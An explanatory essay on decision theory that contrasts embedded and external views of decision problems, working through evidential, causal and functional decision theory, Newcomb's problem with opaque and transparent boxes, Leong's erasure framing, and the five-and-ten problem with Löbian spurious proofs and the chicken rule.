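# Embedded and external views of decision problems: how an agent's knowledge of its own decision rule changes its counterfactuals

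## Two ways to read a decision problem

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will happen. Its standard advice is to maximise expected utility, which means choosing the option whose consequences would be best on average. This advice treats the agent's method of choosing as separate from the situation. Usually that does no harm. A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella can ignore how walkers make decisions, because the rain does not depend on it. But the method can matter, for example when another person has predicted the choice, when a copy of the agent faces the same choice in another room, or when the agent will have to choose again tomorrow. In such cases, an agent that knows its own method also knows something about the world. This can change what it expects from each option, or leave only one option consistent with what it knows. An analyst outside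 the problem can instead consider many kinds of agent and compare how well each does.

### Acts, outcomes and expected utility

An act is something the agent can choose to do, a state is a way the world might be, and an outcome is what an act leads to in a given state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone chooses whether to take an umbrella on a stroll, and it either rains or stays dry. Without the umbrella, the stroll is miserable and wet if it rains and very comfortable if it stays dry. With the umbrella, it is fairly comfortable either way.

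Utility is a number for how much an agent wants an outcome, defined by the agent's preferences between gambles. Suppose someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and we give Cardiff a utility of 1 and Amsterdam a utility of 0. If she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has utility 3/4.

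The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The dry stroll without an umbrella might have a utility of 10, the wet one 0, and the stroll with an umbrella 6. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7, more than the 6 for taking it. If the chance of rain is 50%, the expected utility of leaving it at home falls to 5, so taking it is better.

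The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* opens with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail an exam, so he had better not study. He forgets that studying makes a difference to his chance of passing, unlike carrying an umbrella, which makes no difference to the chance of rain. To avoid his mistake, the calculation has to let the act bear on the chances of the outcomes, and the two standard theories disagree about how to do this.

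Evidential decision theory (EDT), which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, uses ordinary conditional probability:

value of A = Σ P(outcome | A) × u(outcome)

Here P(outcome | A) is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does A, u is utility, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. Causal decision theory (CDT) sums over states that the act does not cause:

value of A = Σ P(K) × u(A and K)

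In David Lewis's version of CDT, each K is a complete hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. Those acts can't affect which K is true, so each K keeps the same probability whichever act the agent is considering.

To see both at work, say that passing is worth 10 to the student, that studying costs him 2, and that it raises his chance of passing from 0.5 to 0.9. By the EDT formula, studying is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (−2) = 7, and not studying is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. For CDT the states cannot be "passes" and "fails", since studying influences which of them comes about. They have to be facts about the student that are already in place:

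| | Would pass either way (0.5) | Would pass only by studying (0.4) | Would fail either way (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | 8 | 8 | −2 |
| Don't study | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted sums are again 7 and 5. EDT and CDT normally agree, but they differ when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, even though the first toss does not affect the second. Acts can be evidence in the same way, and only followers of EDT count that evidence when choosing.

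*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a decision rule of the same name (FDT), which treats a choice as fixing the output of a decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before making its observations. A policy assigns an act to every observation the agent might make.

### The embedded view and the external view

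All these rules need counterfactuals, the situations an agent or analyst considers when asking what would happen if a given act were chosen. These situations can be constructed in different ways. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rational agent who can pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we learn that she took the $1, we can infer that she probably had a good reason, perhaps a strange man nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if we suppose that she took the $1 when in fact she took the $100, she would just be poorer. Her preferences and the arithmetic are the same in both versions, and only the imagined situation differs. Yudkowsky and Soares quote the philosopher James Joyce, who held that decision theories disagree "about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated".

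Chris Leong made this separation explicit in March 2020, in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that an analyst normally applies a method of constructing counterfactuals, a method of evaluating them, or both. Counterfactuals can be constructed by the evidential or the causal method, for example. Methods of evaluating them include expected utility, minimax, which guards against the worst case, and maximax, which aims for the best. In the umbrella example, with a 30% chance of rain, expected utility and maximax both favour leaving the umbrella at home, while minimax favours taking it. All three methods evaluate the same counterfactuals. Someone who switches from EDT to CDT keeps expected utility but constructs the counterfactuals differently.

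The post's main distinction is between an agent evaluating its own options and an outsider evaluating agents. An agent that maximises expected utility compares its counterfactuals and picks the best. If it also has reflective knowledge, meaning knowledge of its own decision rule or source code, this knowledge may alter those counterfactuals. Its decision theory is then, in Leong's words, both "a system of evaluation and a data-point about the world". He calls this the embedded view. On the external view, a utility maximiser stands outside the problem and judges the agents in it by the utility they obtain. Those agents need not maximise anything, so even one that always takes the first option in alphabetical order can be scored. Whether every comparison of this sort is fair is a separate dispute.

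Leong had drawn this distinction about a year earlier. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, from January 2019, contrasted the question "What decision maximises utility?" with the question "What decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser?" The second question covers fewer possibilities. An agent that wants to maximise utility and knows its own code should, he argued, consider only the possibilities in which it is a utility maximiser. An outside observer with the same goal doesn't face this restriction, because the goal belongs to the observer and not to the agent under study. Leong called the restricted kind of problem "reflective" in 2019, and the label "embedded" came later.

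Leong added that external problems can contain embedded agents. The agent may be a physical part of its world, surrounded by predictors and copies of itself, and an observer can still study it from outside. A problem is external because of the standpoint of the person asking the question. Leong therefore thought a surprising amount of theory could be done from outside, even though no real theorist is the unbounded, detached observer that the external view assumes.

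His post names three things that reflective knowledge can inform an agent about: its own later choices, the behaviour of its clones, and the number of expected utility maximisers in the world. Each has an everyday example. Someone who knows that she always finishes a packet of biscuits once it is open is deciding whether to eat the whole packet when she decides whether to open it. If two branches of a bakery set their prices with the same program, a manager who sees it cut the price of bread in her branch can infer a cut in the other, though neither branch influences the other. A driver who always leaves the motorway at the first sign of a queue can take her habit as some evidence that many other drivers do the same and that the side road will be full. The strength of the evidence varies. The bakery manager can be nearly certain, but the driver is generalising from her own behaviour alone.

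### Agents inside their worlds

The term "embedded" belongs to a larger research programme, which Demski and Garrabrant (2019) introduce in *Embedded Agency* with two characters. Alexei plays a video game, seeing only the screen and acting only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head and never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the environment she is trying to improve. She has no clean input and output channels, is smaller than her world, is made of the same kind of parts as the rest of it, and can reason about and change herself. Alexei can treat the game as a function from button presses to results and look for the best input. Emmy has no such function. Which act she takes is one more fact about the world that contains her, and since she will take only one, it is not obvious what it means to call that act the best.

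*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) gives Leong's "data-point" a precise mathematical form. It describes agents whose beliefs range over whole universes that include the agent, so that each agent predicts its own actions as well as its perceptions. The standard "decoupled" agent has beliefs about its environment but not about its own policy. Once a single set of beliefs covers both, the agent's own act becomes evidence about everything that resembles the agent. Agents may resemble each other because they share an origin, as with AI systems built on one base model or organisms with common genes, or because they separately arrived at similar solutions to similar tasks. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that agents of this kind reason in accordance with EDT. Their guarantees about how such agents come to behave require the true universe to be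 among the hypotheses the agent starts with. Demski and Garrabrant doubt that an agent smaller than its world can store even one accurate hypothesis of that sort, so the result is best read as describing an ideal case.

### Problems with only one consistent answer

Self-knowledge can also rule out all but one option, which is more drastic than shifting the odds. In February 2020 Leong published a *Reference Post* on what he calls trivial decision problems, in which the description of the problem, together with what one knows of the agent, is consistent with only one act.

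An agent that cares only about money can see that the left of two envelopes holds $20 and the right holds $30. If the description doesn't specify how the agent chooses, there are two consistent counterfactuals, meaning complete descriptions of the agent and world that contain no contradiction. The agent takes $20 in one and $30 in the other. If we add that the agent always maximises utility, the first counterfactual becomes contradictory, because an agent that always takes the larger sum takes the smaller one. The question of what the agent should do is then trivial, because taking $30 is the only thing it can do. If both envelopes held $30, the added premise would rule out neither choice. Knowing that an agent maximises utility therefore settles its behaviour except when options tie, which is why Leong warned that triviality is more common than one might think.

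This problem does not arise from the external view. An analyst who does not assume that the agent is a maximiser scores an agent that goes left at 20 and one that goes right at 30, so she recommends going right. She reaches the same answer, but by a comparison that the fully informed agent could not make with consistent counterfactuals.

The two formulas cope with this differently. Conditional probability is a ratio: P(outcome | A) is P(outcome and A) divided by P(A). For an agent certain that it will not go left, P(left) is zero, and Demski and Garrabrant point out that the formula then yields 0/0. Yudkowsky and Soares handle this by stipulating that EDT does not consider acts of probability zero. The agent does end up with the $30, but only because no other act is left to consider. Were it certain, for whatever reason, that it would go left, it would go left by the same rule. They credit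 the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn with the observation that sufficiently extreme starting beliefs can lead a follower of EDT to do anything at all. (Agents that prove theorems about their own code run into a related trap.)

CDT does not divide by P(A), so it correctly returns 20 and 30. However, its counterfactual is inconsistent. Until the moment of choice the agent is the sort that goes right, and then, in Leong's description of such cases, it "magically" does the other thing. Leong thinks this doesn't matter much in everyday problems, because one could usually rewrite the agent's past to fit the act and get the same payoffs. The inconsistent counterfactual is then a handy approximation to the consistent one. The approximation fails when something in that past, such as a predictor, was responding to what sort of agent it was dealing with.

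An older response denies that an agent can have such knowledge, at least while deliberating. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (2002), contrasts the first-person perspective of someone deliberating with the third-person perspective of an observer, and distinguishes two claims. The weak thesis is that a deliberating agent never assigns probability one or zero to the options it is choosing among. The strong thesis is that it assigns them no probabilities at all. The weak thesis alone would rule out the envelope problem from the deliberating agent's own perspective. It would also conflict with common knowledge of rationality, a standard assumption in game theory, which implies that each player knows he is rational and so knows he will not choose any option he can identify as irrational. The strong thesis seems to threaten EDT, whose conditional probabilities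 have P(A) in the denominator, though Rabinowicz thinks the theory could survive if agents can have conditional probabilities without unconditional ones.

He is unpersuaded by the arguments for the strong thesis. The philosopher Alan Hájek has also attacked it, arguing in part that people usually know more about their own intentions than onlookers do. Liu and Price (2019) defend a version of it in *Heart of DARCness*. They compare deliberation to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning, where the old reading no longer has authority and the new one is not up yet. They also concede that much of the dispute is about what to count as a probability. Even if they are right, the thesis only partly removes the problem, because its defenders let a deliberating agent assign probabilities to what it will do at other times, so self-knowledge can still bear on later choices. The thesis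 also has an odder consequence for copies. Hájek notes that an agent with no probability for its own act also lacks one for anything it takes to go along with that act, so an agent sure that its copy will match it would have to suspend judgment about the copy as well.

Leong responds by keeping the triviality and adding counterfactuals. A student reasons that the universe settled long ago whether he will pass next week's exam, and goes to the beach. In the *Reference Post*, Leong grants that the student in fact has only one choice and one result. But judging the decision requires adding counterfactuals to the facts, which gives several choices with several results. The student mistakenly combines the fixed result from the first description with the free choice from the second. CDT adds counterfactuals by changing the act and cutting its links to whatever caused it, while FDT changes the output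 of a program and everything that depends on that output. Leong prefers erasure, which drops some of the information about the agent until several consistent options remain.

Taking the external view also restores the agent's options, but Demski and Garrabrant doubt that this settles what the agent should do. They suggest that correct counterfactuals look easy from outside because whoever wrote the problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world and can substitute one agent after another. This separation solves most of the problem, but the agent itself can't rely on it because it can't observe how the world would vary with its choice.

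## Newcomb's problem with opaque and transparent boxes

In Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969, the agent's world includes a prediction of its own choice. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor examined the agent and put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing, or left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. The agent knows this setup but not the prediction, and nothing it does now can change what the boxes contain.

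### Two calculations

Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time, both about agents who take one box and about agents who take two. EDT weights each outcome by its probability given the act:

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

CDT starts from the agent's probability p that the million is already in the opaque box. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the predictor's accuracy makes no difference to the comparison.

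The two theories recommend different choices even when the predictor's accuracy is well below 99%. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) puts the threshold at 50.05%, so EDT favours one box even if the predictor is barely better than chance.

The 99% in EDT's calculation describes agents in general, but the agent needs a probability that takes account of everything it knows, including what it knows about itself. The calculation therefore holds only if, as Neal requires, nothing the agent knows would change its confidence in the prediction, given its act. Self-knowledge can easily violate this condition. In a game-show story he discusses, the predictor has asked a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. If she is one and knows that nearly all such students take both boxes, she can work out that the opaque box is empty before she chooses. Her choice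 then gives her no further evidence about the box, so EDT, like CDT, recommends taking both.

Knowing one's own decision method can have the same effect. Suppose all agents use randomising devices, which make half of them one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2, and the predictor can tell the groups apart. It predicts one-boxing for everyone in the 0.8 group and is right 80% of the time. But an agent who knows she is in this group knows that the million is there, whichever option her device selects.

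### An agent that always takes one box

An agent might know its whole decision rule. An updateless agent always one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, and Leong wrote in *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* that it "kind of doesn't make sense" to ask what it would have scored by two-boxing. If we change only the agent's final action, the million is still in the box and the agent gets $1,001,000, but that action contradicts its rule. If we change the agent before the prediction, the predictor examines a two-boxer and leaves out the million, so the agent gets $1,000, but it is then a different agent.

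A commenter on the post objected that an updateless agent could two-box. The reply was that an agent can only do what its code makes it do, so in a sense an agent whose code makes it one-box never could have two-boxed. The exchange ended in agreement that, in the same sense, an agent whose code makes it two-box never could have one-boxed. A follower of CDT who knows her own rule therefore has the same trouble saying what one-boxing would have earned her, so the argument from code favours neither choice.

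An outside analyst can score a one-boxer and a two-boxer as separate agents. If the predictor is perfect, the one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and the two-boxer gets $1,000. Leong noted in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* that the opaque version needs no erasure when viewed this way. The one-boxer's higher payoff is the basis of the "why ain'cha rich?" argument, to which defenders of two-boxing reply that the predictor rewards irrationality.

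### Seeing the million

Now make both boxes transparent. In Leong's version, a perfect predictor puts in the million if and only if it predicts that the agent would one-box on seeing it there. A policy now has to cover two possible sights, which gives four policies:

| If the million is there | If the box is empty | What the agent finds | What it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one | Takes one | The million | $1,000,000 |
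| Takes one | Takes both | The million | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both | Takes one | An empty box | $0 |
| Takes both | Takes both | An empty box | $1,000 |

No policy earns $1,001,000. An agent that sees the million and knows the predictor is perfect can infer that it will take one box, since no agent that would take both ever sees the money. It can infer this without knowing its own code. The problem is therefore trivial in Leong's sense. EDT now assigns two-boxing probability zero. CDT still values two-boxing at $1,001,000 and recommends it, although an agent that follows CDT will find the box empty.

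Neal points out that if the predictor had to foresee the agent's actual choice, the contrary agent in the table's third row would defeat it. If the predictor expected one-boxing, it would fill the box and the agent would take both. If it expected two-boxing, it would leave the box empty and the agent would take one. Leong's version avoids this problem because the predictor only has to predict what the agent would do on seeing the million. It correctly predicts that the contrary agent would take both boxes, so it leaves the box empty, and the agent takes only that box and gets nothing.

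### Erasure step by step

Leong applies erasure to this case in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*. We begin by dropping all information about which act the agent will take. The sight of the million has to go as well, because it gives the act away. We then look at all the agents that could be in the problem as it now stands. Leong considers two kinds. One-boxers find the million and take it, while two-boxers find an empty box and leave with $1,000. One-boxing does better, so he endorses it. (Erasing less than this, for instance when the agent also has a later choice to make, is harder.)

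The question was first about an agent looking at $1 million, but it is now about an agent at the end of the problem, whatever it saw. Leong thinks it is natural to broaden the question like this. Without the change, there would be no two-boxer to compare, because two-boxers never see the money.

Leong admits to a "slight hitch", which is that a two-boxer can never see the million, yet whether the million is there depends on what the predictor expects the two-boxer to do on seeing it. The predictor therefore seems to need a fact about behaviour in an impossible situation, and anything can be derived from an impossibility.

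Leong had already worked on this gap in *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, using a driver who rescues a stranded hitchhiker only if he predicts that the hitchhiker will pay him once they reach town. One solution is to make the driver slightly fallible. For example, he could draw a number from 1 to 10,000 and, if it is 1, give the hitchhiker a lift whatever he predicts. A hitchhiker who never pays can then end up in town, and we can ask what he does there. But an agent may reasonably treat a perfect predictor differently from one that rarely errs, so Leong wanted an answer for the perfect case too.

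His solution separates a situation from the input that represents it. A program can have a definite response to the signal "the box is full" even if it could never truthfully receive that signal, and the predictor predicts this response. The entry "takes both" under "if the million is there" in the table above is such a response. Leong later realised that updateless decision theory already does something very similar, because its policies include entries for observations that the agent could not consistently make.

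### Objections to erasure

A commenter on *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* denied that an agent has to forget anything. An agent that sees the million knows that it will one-box, yet we can still discuss CDT, which would two-box, and blame it because its followers never see the money. On this view, decisions are "for making bad outcomes inconsistent".

In the critic's own example, a perfect predictor cooks you a meal chosen from those it predicts you will eat. If it serves you something you dislike, you know that you are going to eat it. You should still be someone who refuses such meals, because then the predictor will never serve them. You never actually refuse a meal, but the fact that you would refuse affects what you are served. This is a good argument for assessing acts that contradict what the agent knows. It also assumes that the agent's response to an input is well defined,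 which is close to what Leong proposed for the predictor.

Leong answered that once we allow inconsistent acts, we have no criterion for which ones to consider. The critic thought the agent's algorithm provided one, because a robot has a definite set of possible outputs even if it can reliably predict which it will produce. For the critic, the hard part was working out the consequences of the other outputs. Leong pointed out that not every agent runs through a list of options, and that an outsider might want to criticise an agent for overlooking one.

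The critic also complained that "forgetting" has too many free parameters to be much of a solution. Saying that the right rule for forgetting would give us counterfactuals is like saying that the right counterfactuals would give us a decision theory. Leong conceded that there were many free parameters, but he called the work preliminary and thought it would be easier to justify caring about consistent counterfactuals than contradictory ones. The complaint seems to me a fair one about the 2019 post.

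 The post works through a few cases and gives no general rule for what to forget.

This stemmed from a disagreement about where to start. Leong wanted a criterion that an outside evaluator could use to judge whether an agent had decided well. The critic thought the agent's need to judge for itself was central to the puzzle, and added that the theorist is also inside the world.

By November 2019 Leong had doubts too, writing in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing* that having to forget a full box had always felt "kind of shaky". A two-boxer cannot satisfy three assumptions at once: that it sees the million, that the million is there only if the predictor expects one-boxing, and that the predictor is perfect. Leong proposed relaxing the first to "the agent sees a full box, or the predictor simulates it seeing one", which a two-boxer can satisfy. He added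 that whether a changed problem still counts as the same one is a matter of social convention.

One commenter had written a short program in which two-boxing was a consistent outcome. Leong did not dispute the program but said that someone still had to justify it as an interpretation of the words "you see a full box".

The appeal to convention weakens the case for one-boxing. Suppose we instead relax the assumption that the predictor is perfect and let it err once in a hundred times. A two-boxer can then face a box containing the million and leave with $1,001,000, the possibility causal theorists have in mind. Someone who prefers Leong's reading needs a reason to relax one assumption and keep the other.

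### What it means to suppose the other act

FDT avoids forgetting by having the agent suppose something false. If an agent's decision function outputs one-boxing, the agent evaluates two-boxing by supposing that this same function outputs two-boxing. A function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so this supposition is mathematically false, like supposing that 7 is even.

Schwarz questions this setup in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique based on his referee report for a philosophy journal. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians accept whatever follows from the false assumption. If FDT's supposition worked that way, it would imply that the box is empty, that it contains a million, and that it contains a round square. An agent that stayed certain of basic arithmetic while supposing the falsehood would also have beliefs that violate the laws of probability. It is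 also unclear which of the function's outputs for other problems should stay the same.

Schwarz suggests instead supposing "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This is true of some possible agents and false of others, so supposing it involves no contradiction. He observes that Yudkowsky and Soares take an FDT agent to be certain that she follows FDT, and hold this certainty fixed under every supposition. They therefore need impossible mathematics, because an agent who must keep following FDT can act differently only if FDT itself gives a different answer.

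Schwarz's alternative gives up this reflective knowledge, which makes it similar to erasure. Leong had likewise proposed replacing the function f, wherever someone runs or predicts it, with a similar function f′ that outputs the other act. Leong did not specify how similar f′ has to be, and Schwarz raised his version only as a question.

The two suppositions can also give different advice. In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having children, the man might never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So, Schwarz argues, FDT tells him to have children. If the man supposes only that he is the kind of agent who stays childless, his father's choice need not change, and this argument for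 having children no longer applies. One commenter objected that the example is unfair because followers of FDT and CDT face different payoffs in it.

Schwarz would still reject one-boxing if a consistent supposition were found. He assumes a reliable but fallible predictor, and thinks that someone who can see the million should take both boxes, because how she got there is irrelevant to what she should do now. He also denies that CDT involves impossible suppositions. He says that a two-boxer who considers taking one box imagines her decision function outputting one-boxing, not her hand disobeying it. This is a good answer to Leong if the predictor is fallible, because the predictor has made a mistake in the imagined world. Leong's objection still holds for a perfect predictor, since no such world exists.

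### A causal argument for one box

In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn argues that followers of CDT should one-box. He had long been a committed two-boxer and had accepted the usual excuse that the problem rewards irrationality, but he came to find that excuse self-pitying.

A standard causal diagram of the problem has arrows to the money from both the act and the prediction, but none from the act to the prediction, so two-boxing is better whatever was predicted. Spohn thinks this diagram leaves out the decision. He separates the act of taking the boxes from the agent's "decision situation", the combination of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention and causes the act. A reflexive decision model includes the decision situation as a separate variable.

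Even with this variable added, the right choice depends on where the diagram's arrows go. The philosopher Ellery Eells had drawn a diagram in which some earlier factor influences both the prediction and the decision situation. An agent who knows her own decision situation then learns nothing more about the prediction from her act, so she should take both boxes. In Spohn's diagram, where every arrow runs forward in time, the decision situation itself causes both the act and the prediction. Deciding to one-box therefore helps bring about the million, and CDT recommends it.

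He finds the idea easier to see in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scan will verify the intention, and you keep the money whether or not you drink. If you leave the decision until noon, you will have no reason to drink, and because you know this, you can't sincerely intend to. But you could decide before midnight to drink and resolve not to reopen the question. That decision would cause both the scan result and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of illness.

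Newcomb's problem is harder for Spohn's account, because the agent may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that a rational agent may already have been committed to one-boxing and only discover this by deliberating, just as people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this reply may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and come to the opposite conclusion, and his version of the problem gives them ample time to do so after the boxes are filled. If an agent changes her mind then, she acts on a different decision from the one that influenced the predictor.

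### How the predictor works

Neal argues that CDT gives the right answer in every version of the problem, but that this answer depends on how the predictor works. When the predictor relies on statistics about categories of people, he recommends taking both boxes. He supports this with an "impersonal" version, in which the predictor surveys a sample of the population and makes a single prediction for everyone. If most people one-box, every opaque box contains the million; otherwise, they are all empty.

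Suppose the participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which one. Someone who considers herself typical will take her own choice as evidence about the majority. Under EDT, her expected payoff is $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. Yet within any population, two-boxers leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, because everyone's opaque box has the same contents.

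The external view alone can support either choice, depending on what the analyst compares. Comparing individuals within a population favours two-boxing, but comparing a population of mostly one-boxers with one of mostly two-boxers favours one-boxing, because people in the mostly one-boxing population receive about $1 million more on average. Neal sides with the comparison of individuals, since a single participant's choice does not change the majority.

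He reaches the opposite verdict for a nearly perfect predictor. Accuracy of, say, 99.99% would in his view require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, and he assumes that such a simulation would be conscious. A participant then can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation whose choice determines what goes in the box. Suppose she gives each possibility a probability of one half, and would care about the real person's winnings even if she were the simulation. One-boxing costs $1,000 if she is real and gains $1 million if she is simulated, so CDT values it at

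½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

more than two-boxing. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had given an earlier form of this argument in *Dude, it's like you read my mind*.

Leong thinks that people who reason like this are confused. In *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*, he argues that a predictor may need to simulate only the parts of a mind that matter for the decision, not everything that makes someone who they are. If he is right, a participant could be sure that she was real and not a simulation, and CDT would again recommend taking both boxes. Neal grants that nobody knows whether a person can be simulated accurately enough. He says an AI running on a digital computer would be easy to simulate, but he treats that as a different problem.

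Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, takes an explicitly external view. He imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one decision theory, and scores each theory by the average utility that would result. Let x be the small sum and z the large one. Followers of CDT take both boxes and so gain x. But they lose z more often if the predictor is more likely to expect two-boxing from them than from followers of EDT. Writing Δ for that difference in probability, CDT scores better than EDT when

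Δ < x/z

With the usual sums, x/z is 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, and these stay the same when the policy-maker changes people's decision theory, then Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If the predictor also uses body language or brain activity, which a person's decision theory might affect, EDT does better when Δ exceeds 0.1 percentage points. The result assumes that people have accurate beliefs and that the predictor is accurate enough for followers of EDT to one-box.

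This test concerns how predictions would change if people's decision theories changed, which a good track record does not reveal. A predictor could do very well in today's population using education alone, then fail once the policy-maker intervened. When the predictor relies on fixed categories, Sjölander's scoring favours taking both boxes, as Neal advises. When the predictor simulates people, the scoring favours EDT, because followers of CDT always two-box in Sjölander's model. In Neal's account they one-box in this case, since the person deliberating might be the simulation, whose choice causes the prediction.

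## The five-and-ten problem: an agent that can prove what it will do

In Newcomb's problem, an agent's self-knowledge matters because a predictor has acted on similar information. The five-and-ten problem has no predictor. An agent that cares only about money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it has read its own source code. The setup resembles the envelope problem, except that the agent isn't told how it will choose and has to work that out by proving theorems about itself. Some agents that look sensible end up taking the $5.

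### How the agent comes to take $5

Demski and Garrabrant write the problem as two short programs. The universe program runs the agent and returns a utility of 5 if the agent takes $5 and 10 if it takes $10. The agent program has the code of both programs. It spends a long time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if I take $5, I get x, and if I take $10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it proves one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

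In logic, an "if... then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So "if I take $10, I get $0" is true of any agent that does not take the $10. Logicians call such a statement vacuously true. An agent relies on a spurious counterfactual when it treats a vacuously true statement as information about what an action would lead to.

Let P be the statement "if I take $5, I get 5, and if I take $10, I get 0". The second half looks plainly wrong, but the agent can prove P:

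1. Suppose a proof of P exists. The agent searches for long enough to find it, and since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
2. The universe program then returns 5, so the first half of P is true. The agent has not taken the $10, so the second half is vacuously true.
3. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent's formal system can prove this too, because the argument only requires reading the two programs.
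4. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So a proof of P does exist, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, and stronger systems. He showed that such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. This holds even if the system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true.

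The agent takes the $5 because it has proved that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That conditional is true because the agent takes the $5, so the agent has made no mistake in logic. Thinking for longer doesn't help, since every further proof it finds will be consistent with this one.

Löb's theorem causes trouble outside arithmetic as well. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once they can express sentences that refer to themselves. Two of them, S4 and S5, include the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. If the agent knows this principle, then by Löb's theorem it knows every statement, including the false ones. The paper offers two replacement logics that avoid this result. (The theorem can also be useful: in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) it lets programs that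 read each other's code cooperate.)

### Why the order of the search matters

Demski and Garrabrant admit that their agent is slightly rigged, because it takes the $10 by default and finding a proof can only lead it to take the $5. A fairer agent would look for a proof about the value of taking each bill, then take the bill with the higher proved value. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the universe program is so simple that the correct proofs are very short.

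This depends on the universe staying simple. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (UDT is updateless decision theory), the programmer Vladimir Slepnev imagined adding a long computation to the branch of the program that returns 10. The intended proof about the $10 then has to include that computation, but the spurious proof doesn't, because it is about a branch that never runs. An agent that tries short proofs first may therefore find the spurious one first. Slepnev also noted that if the long branch returned 0, the same agent might choose the right bill because of a spurious proof.

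In *UDT with Known Search Order*, Benson-Tilsen (2014) worked out exactly when the failure happens for one class of agents. Such an agent can ask an oracle whether any statement is provable. For each bill, it goes through the possible payoffs in a fixed order and stores the first payoff for which "if I take this bill, I get this payoff" is provable. It then takes the bill with the highest stored payoff.

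Suppose the first payoff the agent checks is 0 for the $10 bill and 5 for the $5 bill. If it were provable that the agent does not take the $10, then "if I take $10, I get 0" would also be provable. The agent would store 0 for the $10 and 5 for the $5, and take the $5. So a proof that the agent does not take the $10 would guarantee that it doesn't, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

Now suppose the agent checks the value 10 first for the $10 bill. If it found a proof that it does not take the $10, it would store 10 as that bill's value and take the bill, which contradicts the proof. Löb's theorem no longer applies, and the agent takes the $10.

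The failure therefore requires the agent to know not only that a spurious proof exists, but also that its own search will find this proof before the genuine one. Benson-Tilsen showed that if the designer knows only the available acts and the possible payoffs, asking about the highest possible payoff first for every act is the only search order that guarantees the best choice.

### Playing chicken with the universe

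Vladimir Nesov had already found a rule with the same effect. The agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some act, and if it finds one, it takes that act immediately. This is called the "chicken rule", or "playing chicken with the universe". Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) describes an agent that uses it.

His proof that the rule works is short. The agent's formal system can prove "if I take $10, I get 10" from the universe program alone. Suppose it could also prove "if I take $10, I get 0". From these two statements it could then prove that the agent does not take the $10. But the chicken rule would make the agent take it, so the system would have proved a falsehood. So if the system proves only truths, it never proves the spurious statement, and the agent compares 5 with 10 and takes the $10. In Slepnev's own example, Newcomb's problem is written as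 a program that runs the agent once to fill the boxes and again to let it choose, and the agent takes one box.

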